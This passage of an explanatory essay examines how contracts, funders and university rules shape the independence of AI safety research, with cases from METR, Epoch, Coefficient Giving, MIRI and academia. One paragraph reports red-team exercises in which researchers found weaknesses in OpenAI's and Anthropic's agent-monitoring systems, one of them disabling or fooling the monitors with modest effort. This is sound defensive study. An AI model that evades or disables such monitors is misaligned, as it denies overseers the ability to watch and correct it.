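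OpenAI also said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. There is a standard for third-party evaluations in general, though, AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) says METR staff contributed to it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators. But he argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. The restrictions on interviews and internal messages support his view, since employees don't normally need approval to talk to their colleagues.

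Short visits can still produce published findings that a company would rather keep private. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its agents. METR published this in October, before OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

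A dispute over dismissals may make OpenAI's employees more cautious with outsiders. While OpenAI was still finalising its agreements, it fired three employees for what it described as breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, employees may be less frank in approved interviews than the evaluators hope, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

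### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, accepted a different restriction, on disclosing OpenAI's role in its work. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, when OpenAI announced an impressive score for its o3 model.

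Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was providing money, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

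METR's readers usually know which company gave it access, even if they can't see all the evidence. FrontierMath's first readers could see a detailed description of the test but did not know that OpenAI, whose models would be tested on it, had access to most of the answers. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on the problems, and Epoch withheld some of them as a check. Readers could not judge whether these safeguards were adequate while the arrangement was secret.

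The contract did not stop Epoch from publishing unwelcome results. In April 2025 it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%, well below the roughly 25% OpenAI had announced in December 2024. The result shows why the right to publish one's own measurements is valuable, though it does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power.

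### Researchers who use public models

Most academics have no special agreement with a company. They pay for a public model or use a free one, and accept the same terms of service as other customers. They don't have to show the company their papers, so they can usually publish more freely than an evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

Terms of service often restrict the research itself by forbidding users to bypass a model's safeguards, which many safety tests require. A professor who found a way around the safeguards could publish it without the company's permission, but the company could close her account for having tried it. She would then be unable to check whether the next version had the same fault.

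*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Because companies may not want to decide who deserves this protection, the paper suggests letting universities or other independent bodies vet applicants. It also suggests that companies offer a fair appeal to people whose accounts they close.

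Companies reasonably worry that a criminal who wants to break into a hospital could claim to be a researcher, and his prompts may look just like Mara's. Vetting by a university would help, but it would favour people with university posts over independent researchers. Several companies already offer legal protection to people who report ordinary security flaws. Extending that protection to research on model outputs is difficult because it is harder to define a flaw or a responsible test.

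Changing the law might not be enough either, because a company can close a researcher's account without suing. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical protections to study bias and other problems in generative AI. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

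## How funders shape what nonprofits study and say

A researcher who tests public models can publish without a company's permission, but if she works for a nonprofit, her salary usually comes from donors. Redwood Research, for example, took no payment from OpenAI for helping investigate the Hugging Face attack. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

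### How a funder steers research without reviewing it

Suppose Mara, now at a nonprofit evaluator, has two ideas for her next project. She could look for more ways to trick chatbots into helping hackers, or study whether nurses trust hospital chatbots too much. A funder publishes a list of subjects it wants to support, and only the first idea fits. Mara proposes that one and spends most of the application on the kind of harm the funder worries about.

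The funder gives her a restricted one-year grant, so she can't spend the money on the nurses. After nine months she reports her results and asks for a second year. The funder decides whether the work was good enough to continue.

Mara can publish whatever she finds, and the funder may never see a draft. But she never did her study of nurses, so she has no findings from it to publish.

A funder's effect on a field can grow over time. Suppose a funder accepts half the proposals on its favourite subjects and a tenth of the rest. If it receives 100 of each, it pays for 50 favoured projects and 10 others. Researchers notice, and the next year 150 of them propose a favoured subject and only 50 propose something else. At the same acceptance rates, the funder now pays for 75 favoured projects and 5 others. Some of those researchers would have chosen the favoured subjects anyway, so the final numbers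 would exaggerate the funder's influence.

General support gives a nonprofit more freedom than a project grant, because the nonprofit can move money from a project that is going badly to another one. It still has to ask funders for more when the money runs out.

### What Coefficient Giving looks for

Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It invites applications through requests for proposals, which describe the kinds of work it wants to fund.

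Coefficient Giving's technical priorities are easiest to see in its *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which closed in April 2025. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, mostly on grants of between $50,000 and $5 million. The money could pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation.

The funder listed 21 research areas and starred the eight it was most eager to fund. These included finding inputs that make a model misbehave, testing safeguards against a model with bad aims, and studying whether models pretend to share their developers' goals. It marked three areas with a dagger to show that proposals in them would face a high bar: new types of model that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to controlling AI much smarter than humans. It told applicants who were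 considering several areas to avoid those three.

A theorist who thought the rest of the field was on the wrong track would therefore have had a harder time getting funded than an engineer with a new attack on chatbots. Coefficient Giving admitted that its list was "biased toward" areas its grant evaluators knew, and said it wasn't meant to rank subjects by objective importance. There is a reasonable case for this bias, since a funder that pays for work its staff can't judge will probably waste some money. But it puts researchers with unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage, and they can do little about the staff's expertise.

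Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open only to work likely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risks. A study of whether hiring software discriminates against older people would probably have failed this test, however good it was. Applicants could propose work in six areas, including law, international agreements and the policies of frontier companies. Coefficient Giving generally preferred applicants to work with an established institution.

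When it closed this call, Coefficient Giving said its staff would spend more time finding important gaps themselves. Its technical staff also mentor trainees from the MATS programme, whose tasks can include pitching neglected work to potential grantees, according to the programme's description of the placement, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. The call includes a list of specific ideas.

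Starting a nonprofit to carry out a funder's idea may be the best way to get people working on a problem that everyone else has overlooked. It also gives the funder more control over the agenda, because such a nonprofit will find it harder to drop the idea it started with than one that brought its own idea to the funder.

### How much freedom grantees have

In its governance call, Coefficient Giving said it expected many strong applicants to disagree significantly with most of its AI staff. It also told them that knowing its general outlook would improve their chances. An applicant can understand that outlook and still reject it, but she will probably have to argue in the funder's terms.

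Coefficient Giving describes its general support as unrestricted, so an organisation can spend it according to its own priorities. But it sets a higher bar for these grants and expects the organisation's future plans to match its past successes closely. Unrestricted money therefore goes mainly to organisations that plan to continue their existing work. If a nonprofit known for testing chatbots wanted to move into military drones, Coefficient Giving would recommend applying for a project grant instead.

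Coefficient Giving's first governance grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It would then consider renewing a grant, possibly at a larger scale, once it had more evidence of success. This protects the funder from committing $10 million to a team that turns out to be ineffective, but it also favours research that produces results quickly. If Mara has a one-year grant and needs three months to arrange the next one, she has nine months to produce a result. A study that follows hospitals for two years would have no results by then.

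### Coefficient Giving's share of the money

Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders of AI safety research outside companies, but there seems to be no reliable recent estimate of its share. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, draws on public sources, so it can't include gifts that donors keep private.

Grants that pass through several organisations make the share harder to calculate. The research nonprofit FAR.AI gives grants to academics and independent researchers using a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*. Counting both the original grant and the smaller ones would give a total of $24 million, while counting only the smaller ones would make FAR.AI look like an independent source of money. FAR.AI has some influence of its own because it chooses the projects, but its programme would struggle if Coefficient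 Giving stopped funding it.

Any estimate also depends on what counts as AI safety funding. Including the salaries that frontier companies pay their own safety staff would make Coefficient Giving's share much smaller.

### One funder or five

Suppose two nonprofits each have 20 employees, an annual budget of $5 million and $2.5 million in savings. The first gets $4.5 million from one foundation and the rest from small donors. The second gets $1 million from each of five foundations. Each nonprofit then loses one foundation's funding.

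| | One dominant funder | Five equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| Income left | $0.5 million | $4 million |
| Employees it can still pay from income | 2 | 16 |
| Time its savings would cover the gap | Under 7 months | 2.5 years |

The first nonprofit has to replace its funder almost immediately or close. The second has over two years to find another donor, and would lose four jobs if it couldn't. But if its grants are restricted, it may lose an entire project. The other four foundations might be paying for work on biology and cybersecurity, in which case the nonprofit couldn't use their money to continue Mara's chatbot tests.

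The first nonprofit's director also has more reason to worry about what her staff say in public. If Mara wants to write that the foundation's favourite research area is a dead end, the director may worry about the other 19 employees' salaries, even if the foundation has threatened no one and might welcome the criticism.

With five funders, though, the second nonprofit may need to write five applications and five sets of reports for people with different priorities. One patient foundation that understands the research could leave a nonprofit's staff with more time and freedom than five impatient ones.

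A funder can also leave a field for reasons unrelated to anyone's findings. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for research on using AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. Less than three weeks later, in an update to its *Request for Proposals*, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It continued to evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than it had announced.

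### METR's donors

METR resembles the second nonprofit more than the first. It names many supporters, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, but one of them may give far more than the others. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, for work including risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents.

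Unlike Accenture, METR doesn't accept payment for assessing the risks of companies' models, so it can't lose a fee by publishing a harsh report. METR also says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct.

However, METR accepts what it describes as a significant amount of free use of the companies' models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If a company stopped providing this, METR's costs would rise, so refusing money doesn't make METR completely independent of the companies.

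METR's rule doesn't cover shareholders either. METR's supporters include donors who act on the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026). This shows how hard it is to find large donors in this field who have no stake in the companies, though it doesn't show that Tallinn has influenced a METR report.

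METR's *Why donate?* argues that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps METR's evaluations trustworthy, and that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research. METR can spend gifts made through its recommended donation website on anything, so small donors can give it freedom that a much larger restricted grant wouldn't.

### Government and company grants

Governments and companies sometimes pay into the same fund. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for about 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers, along with public agencies and philanthropists.

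OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and said the money would not influence how the institute chose projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. It also said outside teams could explore ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. A researcher critical of OpenAI is better off applying to the institute than to OpenAI directly, because OpenAI doesn't choose between her and a friendlier applicant. But OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the total. If OpenAI left, the institute might have to drop about 12 projects of average size, so it has some reason to keep OpenAI happy.

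Another joint programme, funded by Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, offers $10 million for research on the risks of AI agents that interact with one another. Its rules forbid lobbying, political activity and efforts to influence legislation, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. A grantee who found that two companies' agents could collude to raise prices could publish the result but couldn't use the grant to campaign for a law against such collusion.

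The same call limits indirect costs, such as rent and administration, to 10% on projects that Schmidt Sciences funds. A project with $200,000 of direct costs could claim only about $20,000 for indirect costs. A university can probably cover the rest more easily than a small nonprofit, which may need general support from another funder before it can afford to take the grant.

### Critics of funders' influence

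Some critics worry that the people who fund safety research have made money from AI. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) notes that founders and investors who are accelerating the industry also spend billions to shape its effects on society. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of frontier companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public.

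Anthropic has since done so, according to Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026). Chen asks what would happen to safety funding if frontier companies lost around 80% of their value within two years. He suspects Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. If he is right, the nonprofit with five funders is less secure than it looks. Its income would fall from $5 million to $1 million if all five cut their grants by 80% at once, and it could then pay only four people.

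One commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might not matter much, because the money would do less good if AI had stalled. A donor might find that somewhat reassuring, but it would be less reassuring to a nonprofit whose staff had just lost their jobs. The argument also depends on the assumption that a fall in share prices would mean less danger from the models companies had already built.

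A funder who owns AI shares might also avoid supporting research that could lower the share price. Tuna said in Forbes India's *Change agents* that she and Moskovitz had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They plan to give away any significant return. They no longer profit personally if Anthropic does well, but they would still have more money for charity. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November. That was about 2% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's fortune and the couple's foundation, so it probably didn't dominate their decisions. The couple and their foundation own no stake in OpenAI.

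Tallinn's published priorities are evidence against the simplest version of this criticism. They include speed limits on training runs, liability laws and global off switches, some of which would probably lower the value of his Anthropic shares. His fund planned to give away $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. A nonprofit that wanted to campaign for such measures might do better applying to his fund than to one that forbids lobbying, which is one advantage of having several funders with different priorities.

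Funders also have too little time to examine every idea. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has advised Tallinn's fund on grants, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications and relied heavily on rules of thumb, even though he worked more hours than the fund required. FAR.AI has dealt with a similar shortage by considering only researchers whom established experts nominate. Both approaches probably favor people who are already well connected. Tallinn's fund reduces its dependence on any one adviser by using six for its main round and three for each of two smaller ones, but all the advisers work within priorities that Tallinn sets.

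### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

A nonprofit can also restrict its own publications without a funder asking it to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied the theory of how to build AI that does what people intend. In November 2018, it announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) explains why.

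Soares mainly worried that a better theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the possible error in a calculation and doesn't make computers faster, so publishing a similar discovery about AI would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it helped researchers invent systems that can. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make.

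He also thought openness was making his colleagues worse at research. Some of them avoided promising ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas would be safe to share. At closed MIRI retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, researchers reported being able to think more freely. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with each other first and consider publication later.

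Finally, Soares doubted that outsiders were missing much, because he considered most of MIRI's work at the time too confused to be useful to other researchers. He also wanted to spend his time on new research rather than on explaining that work.

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would get less feedback, find it harder to recruit, and be less able to help researchers elsewhere. Donors would also have more trouble judging whether its work deserved support. Soares said these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it now seemed workable partly because money had become less of a problem. An organisation that had to show a funder new papers every year could hardly have adopted such a policy.

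MIRI's leaders had no product to protect, so their motives differed from those of a company that hides a failed safety test. But MIRI's policy of limiting publication made it harder for outsiders to check their reasoning. MIRI could have spent years on a mistaken idea that an outside critic might have caught quickly. The policy also let researchers explore ideas freely, but not decide individually whether to publish them.

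MIRI has since become much more public. In 2018, Soares said it would leave outreach largely to others, but in 2026 it was collecting signatures for a march on Washington, which it planned to hold if 100,000 people signed up. This change doesn't show whether secrecy helped its research, since nobody can compare the results with what MIRI would have discovered if it had worked openly.

### METR's approach to surprising results

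METR has dealt with a different editorial problem, how to publish a result that people are likely to misunderstand. In August 2025, it released notes on the tradeoffs in communicating surprising or nuanced findings. It had recently run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, even though they believed the tools made them faster.

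METR's trial found that AI slowed down programmers who were working on software projects they already knew well. A headline saying that AI slows programmers down would have been easy to remember but possibly wrong for most programmers. In its summary of the trial, METR called the result a snapshot of AI's abilities in early 2025 in one specific setting. If METR had added ten more qualifications, fewer readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion, but fewer would have read as far as the result.

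The finding was also awkward for METR, whose donors tend to worry that AI is improving quickly. Its funding didn't stop it from publishing evidence against that view.

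## What academic freedom protects in universities, and what limits it

METR, as an organisation, chose to publish its awkward result. A professor with the same result wouldn't have needed anyone's agreement, because academic freedom lets her publish her findings regardless of what her university thinks of them. But this right mainly limits what her employer can do. It doesn't oblige anyone to fund her next study, lend her computers or let her test an unreleased model.

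### What the right covers

American universities usually refer to the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges agreed on. It promises teachers "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results" if they perform their other academic duties adequately. "Teacher" includes university researchers who don't teach. Under the statement, professors should reach an understanding with their university before doing research for money.

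Professors may also speak as citizens without censorship or discipline, though they should be accurate, show restraint and make clear that they aren't speaking for the university. Under a 1964 interpretation, a university can't dismiss a professor for her opinions unless they clearly show that she is unfit for her job. If Mara were a professor, she could tell a newspaper that no chatbot on the market was safe for hospitals, even if this annoyed a company that funded the university. METR asks its staff to avoid such sweeping remarks.

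The 1940 Statement binds a university mainly through contracts and rules that adopt its terms, because it isn't a law. The US Supreme Court has called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment. But the amendment restrains governments, so it gives a professor at a private university little protection against her employer.

The Office for Students, which regulates England's universities, quotes the country's legal definition of academic freedom in *Regulatory advice 24* (2025). Academic staff have the freedom, within the law, "to question and test received wisdom" and to put forward controversial or unpopular opinions without risking their jobs, their privileges at the university or their chances of promotion. Including promotion is useful because a university can punish a researcher without firing her by refusing to promote her.

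It is less clear how well the English right works when a university ignores it. Since 1 September 2026, academic staff and applicants for academic posts have been able to complain to the regulator for free, according to the Office for Students' *OfS publishes rules and updates guidance*. The regulator expects to complete most reviews within six months. It can recommend that a university reinstate a research programme, which is weaker than ordering it to do so.

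The government dropped a planned right for individuals to sue. The Department for Education (2025) mentioned fears that it might lead universities to put hateful speech ahead of people at risk of harassment. The regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), fined Sussex University £585,000 in 2025 over freedom of speech, but a court overturned the fine in April 2026, according to Bates Wells' *OfS revises freedom of speech guidance following Sussex v OfS*. The court found, among other things, that the regulator had misunderstood "freedom of speech within the law" and that bias had affected its decision.

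### Who holds it in practice

Four people in the same laboratory can have very different amounts of freedom. The table describes typical arrangements and includes the AAUP's standards for the two kinds of professor.

| Position | Job security | Who usually chooses the project |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | Dismissal only for adequate cause, apart from retirement and financial emergencies | The professor |
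| Junior professor | Probation of up to seven years | The professor, with the tenure decision in mind |
| Postdoctoral researcher on a grant | A contract that ends when the money does | The professor who won the grant |
| Doctoral student | A place that depends on progress and often on the adviser's funding | The student and the adviser |

A tenured professor's protection is largely procedural. If her university wants to dismiss her and she disputes the facts, the AAUP's standards entitle her to written charges, a hearing with an adviser of her choice, and a full record of the hearing. Both a faculty committee and the governing board should consider the case. By comparison, Timnit Gebru's manager at Google read her the objections to her paper from a confidential document.

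A junior professor formally has the same academic freedom as her tenured colleagues. But her probation lasts at most seven years, and the university must tell her at least a year before it ends if it won't keep her, so she has at most six years to impress her colleagues. If they reject her because they dislike her views, they can say her papers weren't good enough, and she would find it hard to prove the real reason. The AAUP recommends a complaints procedure for this situation.

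Postdoctoral researchers, who have doctorates but no permanent post, may have an even weaker position. English law counts them as academic staff, since the definition includes people on fixed-term contracts. But a postdoc hired on a professor's two-year grant to test image-recognition software can't decide to study chatbots instead. Her job ends when the contract does, without anyone having to dismiss her. She will probably need a reference from the same professor, which gives her a good reason not to publish an attack on a theory he favours.

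Doctoral students fall partly outside these protections. The AAUP extends academic freedom to teaching assistants on the basis of their teaching responsibilities. The English rules define people on research programmes as students, and students must take free speech complaints to a separate adjudicator. A student whom the university also employs to teach may count as both a student and a member of staff.

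A student's adviser may limit her research more than the university does. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them about the obstacles to research with human participants. One doctoral student's adviser wanted only to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" more important subjects while appearing to do an ordinary AI doctorate. Another student's mentors opposed working with human participants at all.

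Nobody censored these students, and they could presumably have published anything they finished, but they had little control over their research agendas. Seventeen volunteers can't show how common this is, especially since people interested in human research were more likely to agree to an interview.

### How universities handle a sponsor's review

When a company pays for research at a university, the contract usually determines how long the company can delay publication. Under the policies described earlier, a sponsor can delay a paper by up to 60 days at the University of Oregon and up to 120 days under the Ohio rule, but cannot veto it.

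A professor in Oregon who sends her sponsor a finished paper on 1 March can publish it by 30 April. Under the Ohio rule, she might have to wait until 29 June. Both delays are shorter than Google DeepMind's six-month embargo, and disliking the conclusion doesn't entitle the sponsor to extend them. But Ohio's 120 days is long enough to miss a conference deadline, which could matter a lot to a student who needs one more paper before she looks for a job.

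Disputes over the sponsor's confidential information are more difficult. Suppose a company gives the professor records of 10,000 conversations with its chatbot, and she finds dangerous medical advice in 300 of them. The contract lets her publish her results but forbids her to disclose the company's data. She considers the 3% failure rate a result, but the company's lawyer argues that publishing it would disclose the data. The University of Texas System advises checking a contract's confidentiality and ownership clauses to prevent this sort of dispute. A careful contract would explicitly allow her to publish totals and percentages.

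A university's policy protects only work done under the university's contracts. If a professor spends two days a week at a company, she will normally sign the company's employment agreement. The company's reviewers can then block papers about her work there, even papers on ideas she would have been free to publish if she had had them at the university.

A sponsor that can't veto publication can still decline to renew the grant after an embarrassing paper, and it doesn't have to explain why. A nonprofit's funder can do the same.

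### The fundamental research exclusion

Export law gives American universities another reason to refuse sponsors a veto. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. Many laboratories employ foreign students, so they would need to check constantly who was allowed to see what.

The fundamental research exclusion spares them most of this work. It goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from research ordinarily kept secret for commercial or national security reasons. Its policy was to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify them where national security required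 control.

The export rules make this policy a condition. For work to qualify, researchers must intend to publish the results and must not have accepted restrictions on publishing them. A sponsor may still briefly review a paper to protect a patent or to check that it doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. If the sponsor can forbid publication because it dislikes the results, the work doesn't qualify.

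Suppose a professor has six doctoral students, two of them foreign citizens. She accepts $400,000 from a company to study attacks on AI systems and agrees that the company must approve her papers. The agreement changes neither the research nor the students, but because of it the university has to find out whether export rules control the project's technology. If they do, the university may need a government licence before the two foreign students can take part, and it might have to keep them out of meetings until it gets one.

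Research that loses the exclusion may still be legal to share, because much technology needs no licence for export to most countries. If the company later drops its restrictions, the results can qualify again. The exclusion covers researchers' findings but not everything a sponsor gives them. For example, a company's confidential source code remains subject to export law even if the professor is free to publish her conclusions.

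The exclusion gives the university's lawyers a reason to object, on behalf of a professor's students, to a company's veto. The professor may be tempted to accept the veto because the company offers something she can't get elsewhere, such as a private model, and she may think that only her own freedom is at risk.

### How many professors have ties to companies

A professor's ties to technology companies can last much longer than the contract for any one project. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) searched the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

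Of the 149 professors whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of these companies. The share with any tie, including past employment or company money for graduate study, was 84% (125 of the 148 professors with enough information). Among professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020, it was 97% (32 of 33).

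These percentages leave out professors whose CVs gave too little information. The 52% excludes 118 such professors, and it would fall to 29% if none of them had received a company grant or rise to 73% if all of them had. The 97% also counts anyone whose only tie to a company was a summer internship as a student.

About 58% of professors who worked on AI of any kind had received direct company funding, and the share was the same among those who had published on ethics. These figures don't show that companies were particularly interested in buying ethicists' goodwill. The companies may just have been paying for AI research.

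Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, which funded university science for decades. The tobacco industry's research council paid for plenty of good work, but much of it was on the basic science of cancer rather than the effects of smoking. This gave scientists who wanted the money a reason to avoid studying those effects, without anyone having to alter their results. Internal documents that emerged in lawsuits showed the industry's intentions. No comparable documents exist for AI, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies mean to influence academics. They also acknowledge that technology has probably done more good than tobacco.

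*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) gives a much lower number because it counts only company funding that papers acknowledge. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, and governments and nonprofits funded 51%.

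A professor who once worked at Google but is now funded by government grants would count as having a tie in the first study but not in the second. The second study also misses funding that authors forgot to disclose. Neither study shows what share of today's AI safety professors depend on a frontier company.

Authors often don't disclose their industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found discernible industry ties in half the papers it examined, while only one in five disclosed any. After including the ties of reviewers and editors, it estimated that only one paper in five had probably stayed independent of industry throughout. AI safety research may be better or worse in this respect, but it involves some of the same companies.

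One of the two main proposals for dealing with this is disclosure. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), scientists generally know they should declare payments and shares, but they vary in whether they declare past funding or special access to data. If a journal asked about all of these, an editor could ensure that at least one reviewer had no ties to the company, and readers would know which studies to treat more carefully.

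Abdalla and Abdalla prefer cutting or severely limiting ties with companies to disclosing them, because disclosure tells readers about a conflict of interest without removing it. A professor who discloses Google's funding in her paper still wants Google to fund the next one. But without these ties, AI researchers could lose access to company data and models that they can't get any other way. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest laws that would force companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems, which would solve much of this problem.

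### Computing power and access to models

A professor with tenure, no sponsor and no conflict of interest can still be unable to study the AI system she is worried about. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) cite the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry as a sign of how far AI research has moved from universities to companies. Half of the prize went to two DeepMind scientists for work they did there.

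Chesterman and Loy think universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier. Universities could instead judge the quality of research, keep track of where knowledge comes from and act as a counterweight to private interests. This role suits much of safety research, which checks companies' claims about their products. This work would also be cheaper than training a frontier model.

But checking a claim requires access too. Professor Mara tests a public chatbot in January and reports 38 failures in 98 trials. In March, the company replaces the model. In June, a journal reviewer reasonably asks for 50 more trials, but the original model is no longer available. The company's terms of service may also forbid the test. Mara could avoid both problems by studying a model whose weights she can download and keep, though such models are usually less capable than the best private ones.

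A university researcher's freedom to choose a question doesn't help her much if only a company can answer it. She may choose a different question, and that choice will look entirely free even though this limit influenced it.

### Peer review and promotion

Academics also limit one another. A professor may submit any paper she likes, but other researchers decide whether to accept it, and her senior colleagues count the acceptances when they consider her for promotion.

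This makes publication in a journal or at a conference much more important to academics than to company staff. Houssard found that 23.2% of papers by purely academic teams reached full publication, compared with 14.3% for mixed academic and company teams and 4.7% for purely company teams. The low company figure suggests that company researchers can post a draft and move on, while academics need formal acceptance for their careers. It isn't evidence of suppression, because most of the papers were already available online as drafts.

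Academics who need papers accepted have a reason to choose work they can publish quickly. One researcher told Bo et al. that a colleague who ran large studies with human participants wanted to go back to building benchmarks, which can be finished in a few months. A junior professor with six years to earn tenure might complete ten benchmark papers in the time it takes to run two long studies of hospital staff. The two studies could be more useful to hospitals, but she would have to persuade a tenure committee that they were worth more than ten benchmark papers.

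Reviewers' tastes also matter. Bo and colleagues asked researchers to rate methods for studying four risks, ranging from the erosion of people's skills to human extinction. For current and serious risks, researchers who study AI in its social setting rated methods with human participants 0.74 points higher than methods without them. For technical researchers, the estimated difference was 0.42 points. Both groups valued such work, so a good study wouldn't necessarily face hostile reviewers. But these are survey opinions, and people may judge more harshly when they have to reject most of the papers they review.

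A few interviewees described stronger pressure. One woman, a technical researcher in a very theoretical group, avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as women's work. No rule barred this research, and no sponsor would have objected.

Company money can make promotion easier. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, 12% of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers with no acknowledged funding. Companies may have picked researchers who were already doing well, so the money may not have caused the difference. Even so, a junior professor who sees these numbers has a reason to seek company funding before her tenure decision.

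### What researchers in other sectors think of universities

Career and publication pressures ranked surprisingly low among the obstacles to human research in Bo and colleagues' survey. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect), they averaged about 1, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. Researchers who have neither the time nor the money for a study may never get far enough to worry about its effect on their careers.

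About 71% of the people surveyed worked in universities. Of the 17 interviewees, 14 were academics, two worked for nonprofits, one worked in industry and none worked for a government. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people see academia than of how the four types of employer compare.

A manager at a nonprofit policy organisation thought universities were the best place for human research because they had ethics committees and were more neutral, so the organisation paid for student fellowships at universities instead of running the studies itself. The manager distrusted evidence from companies, which have a commercial interest in making their models seem robust. The industry researcher also worried about the influence of commercially motivated organisations on the field.

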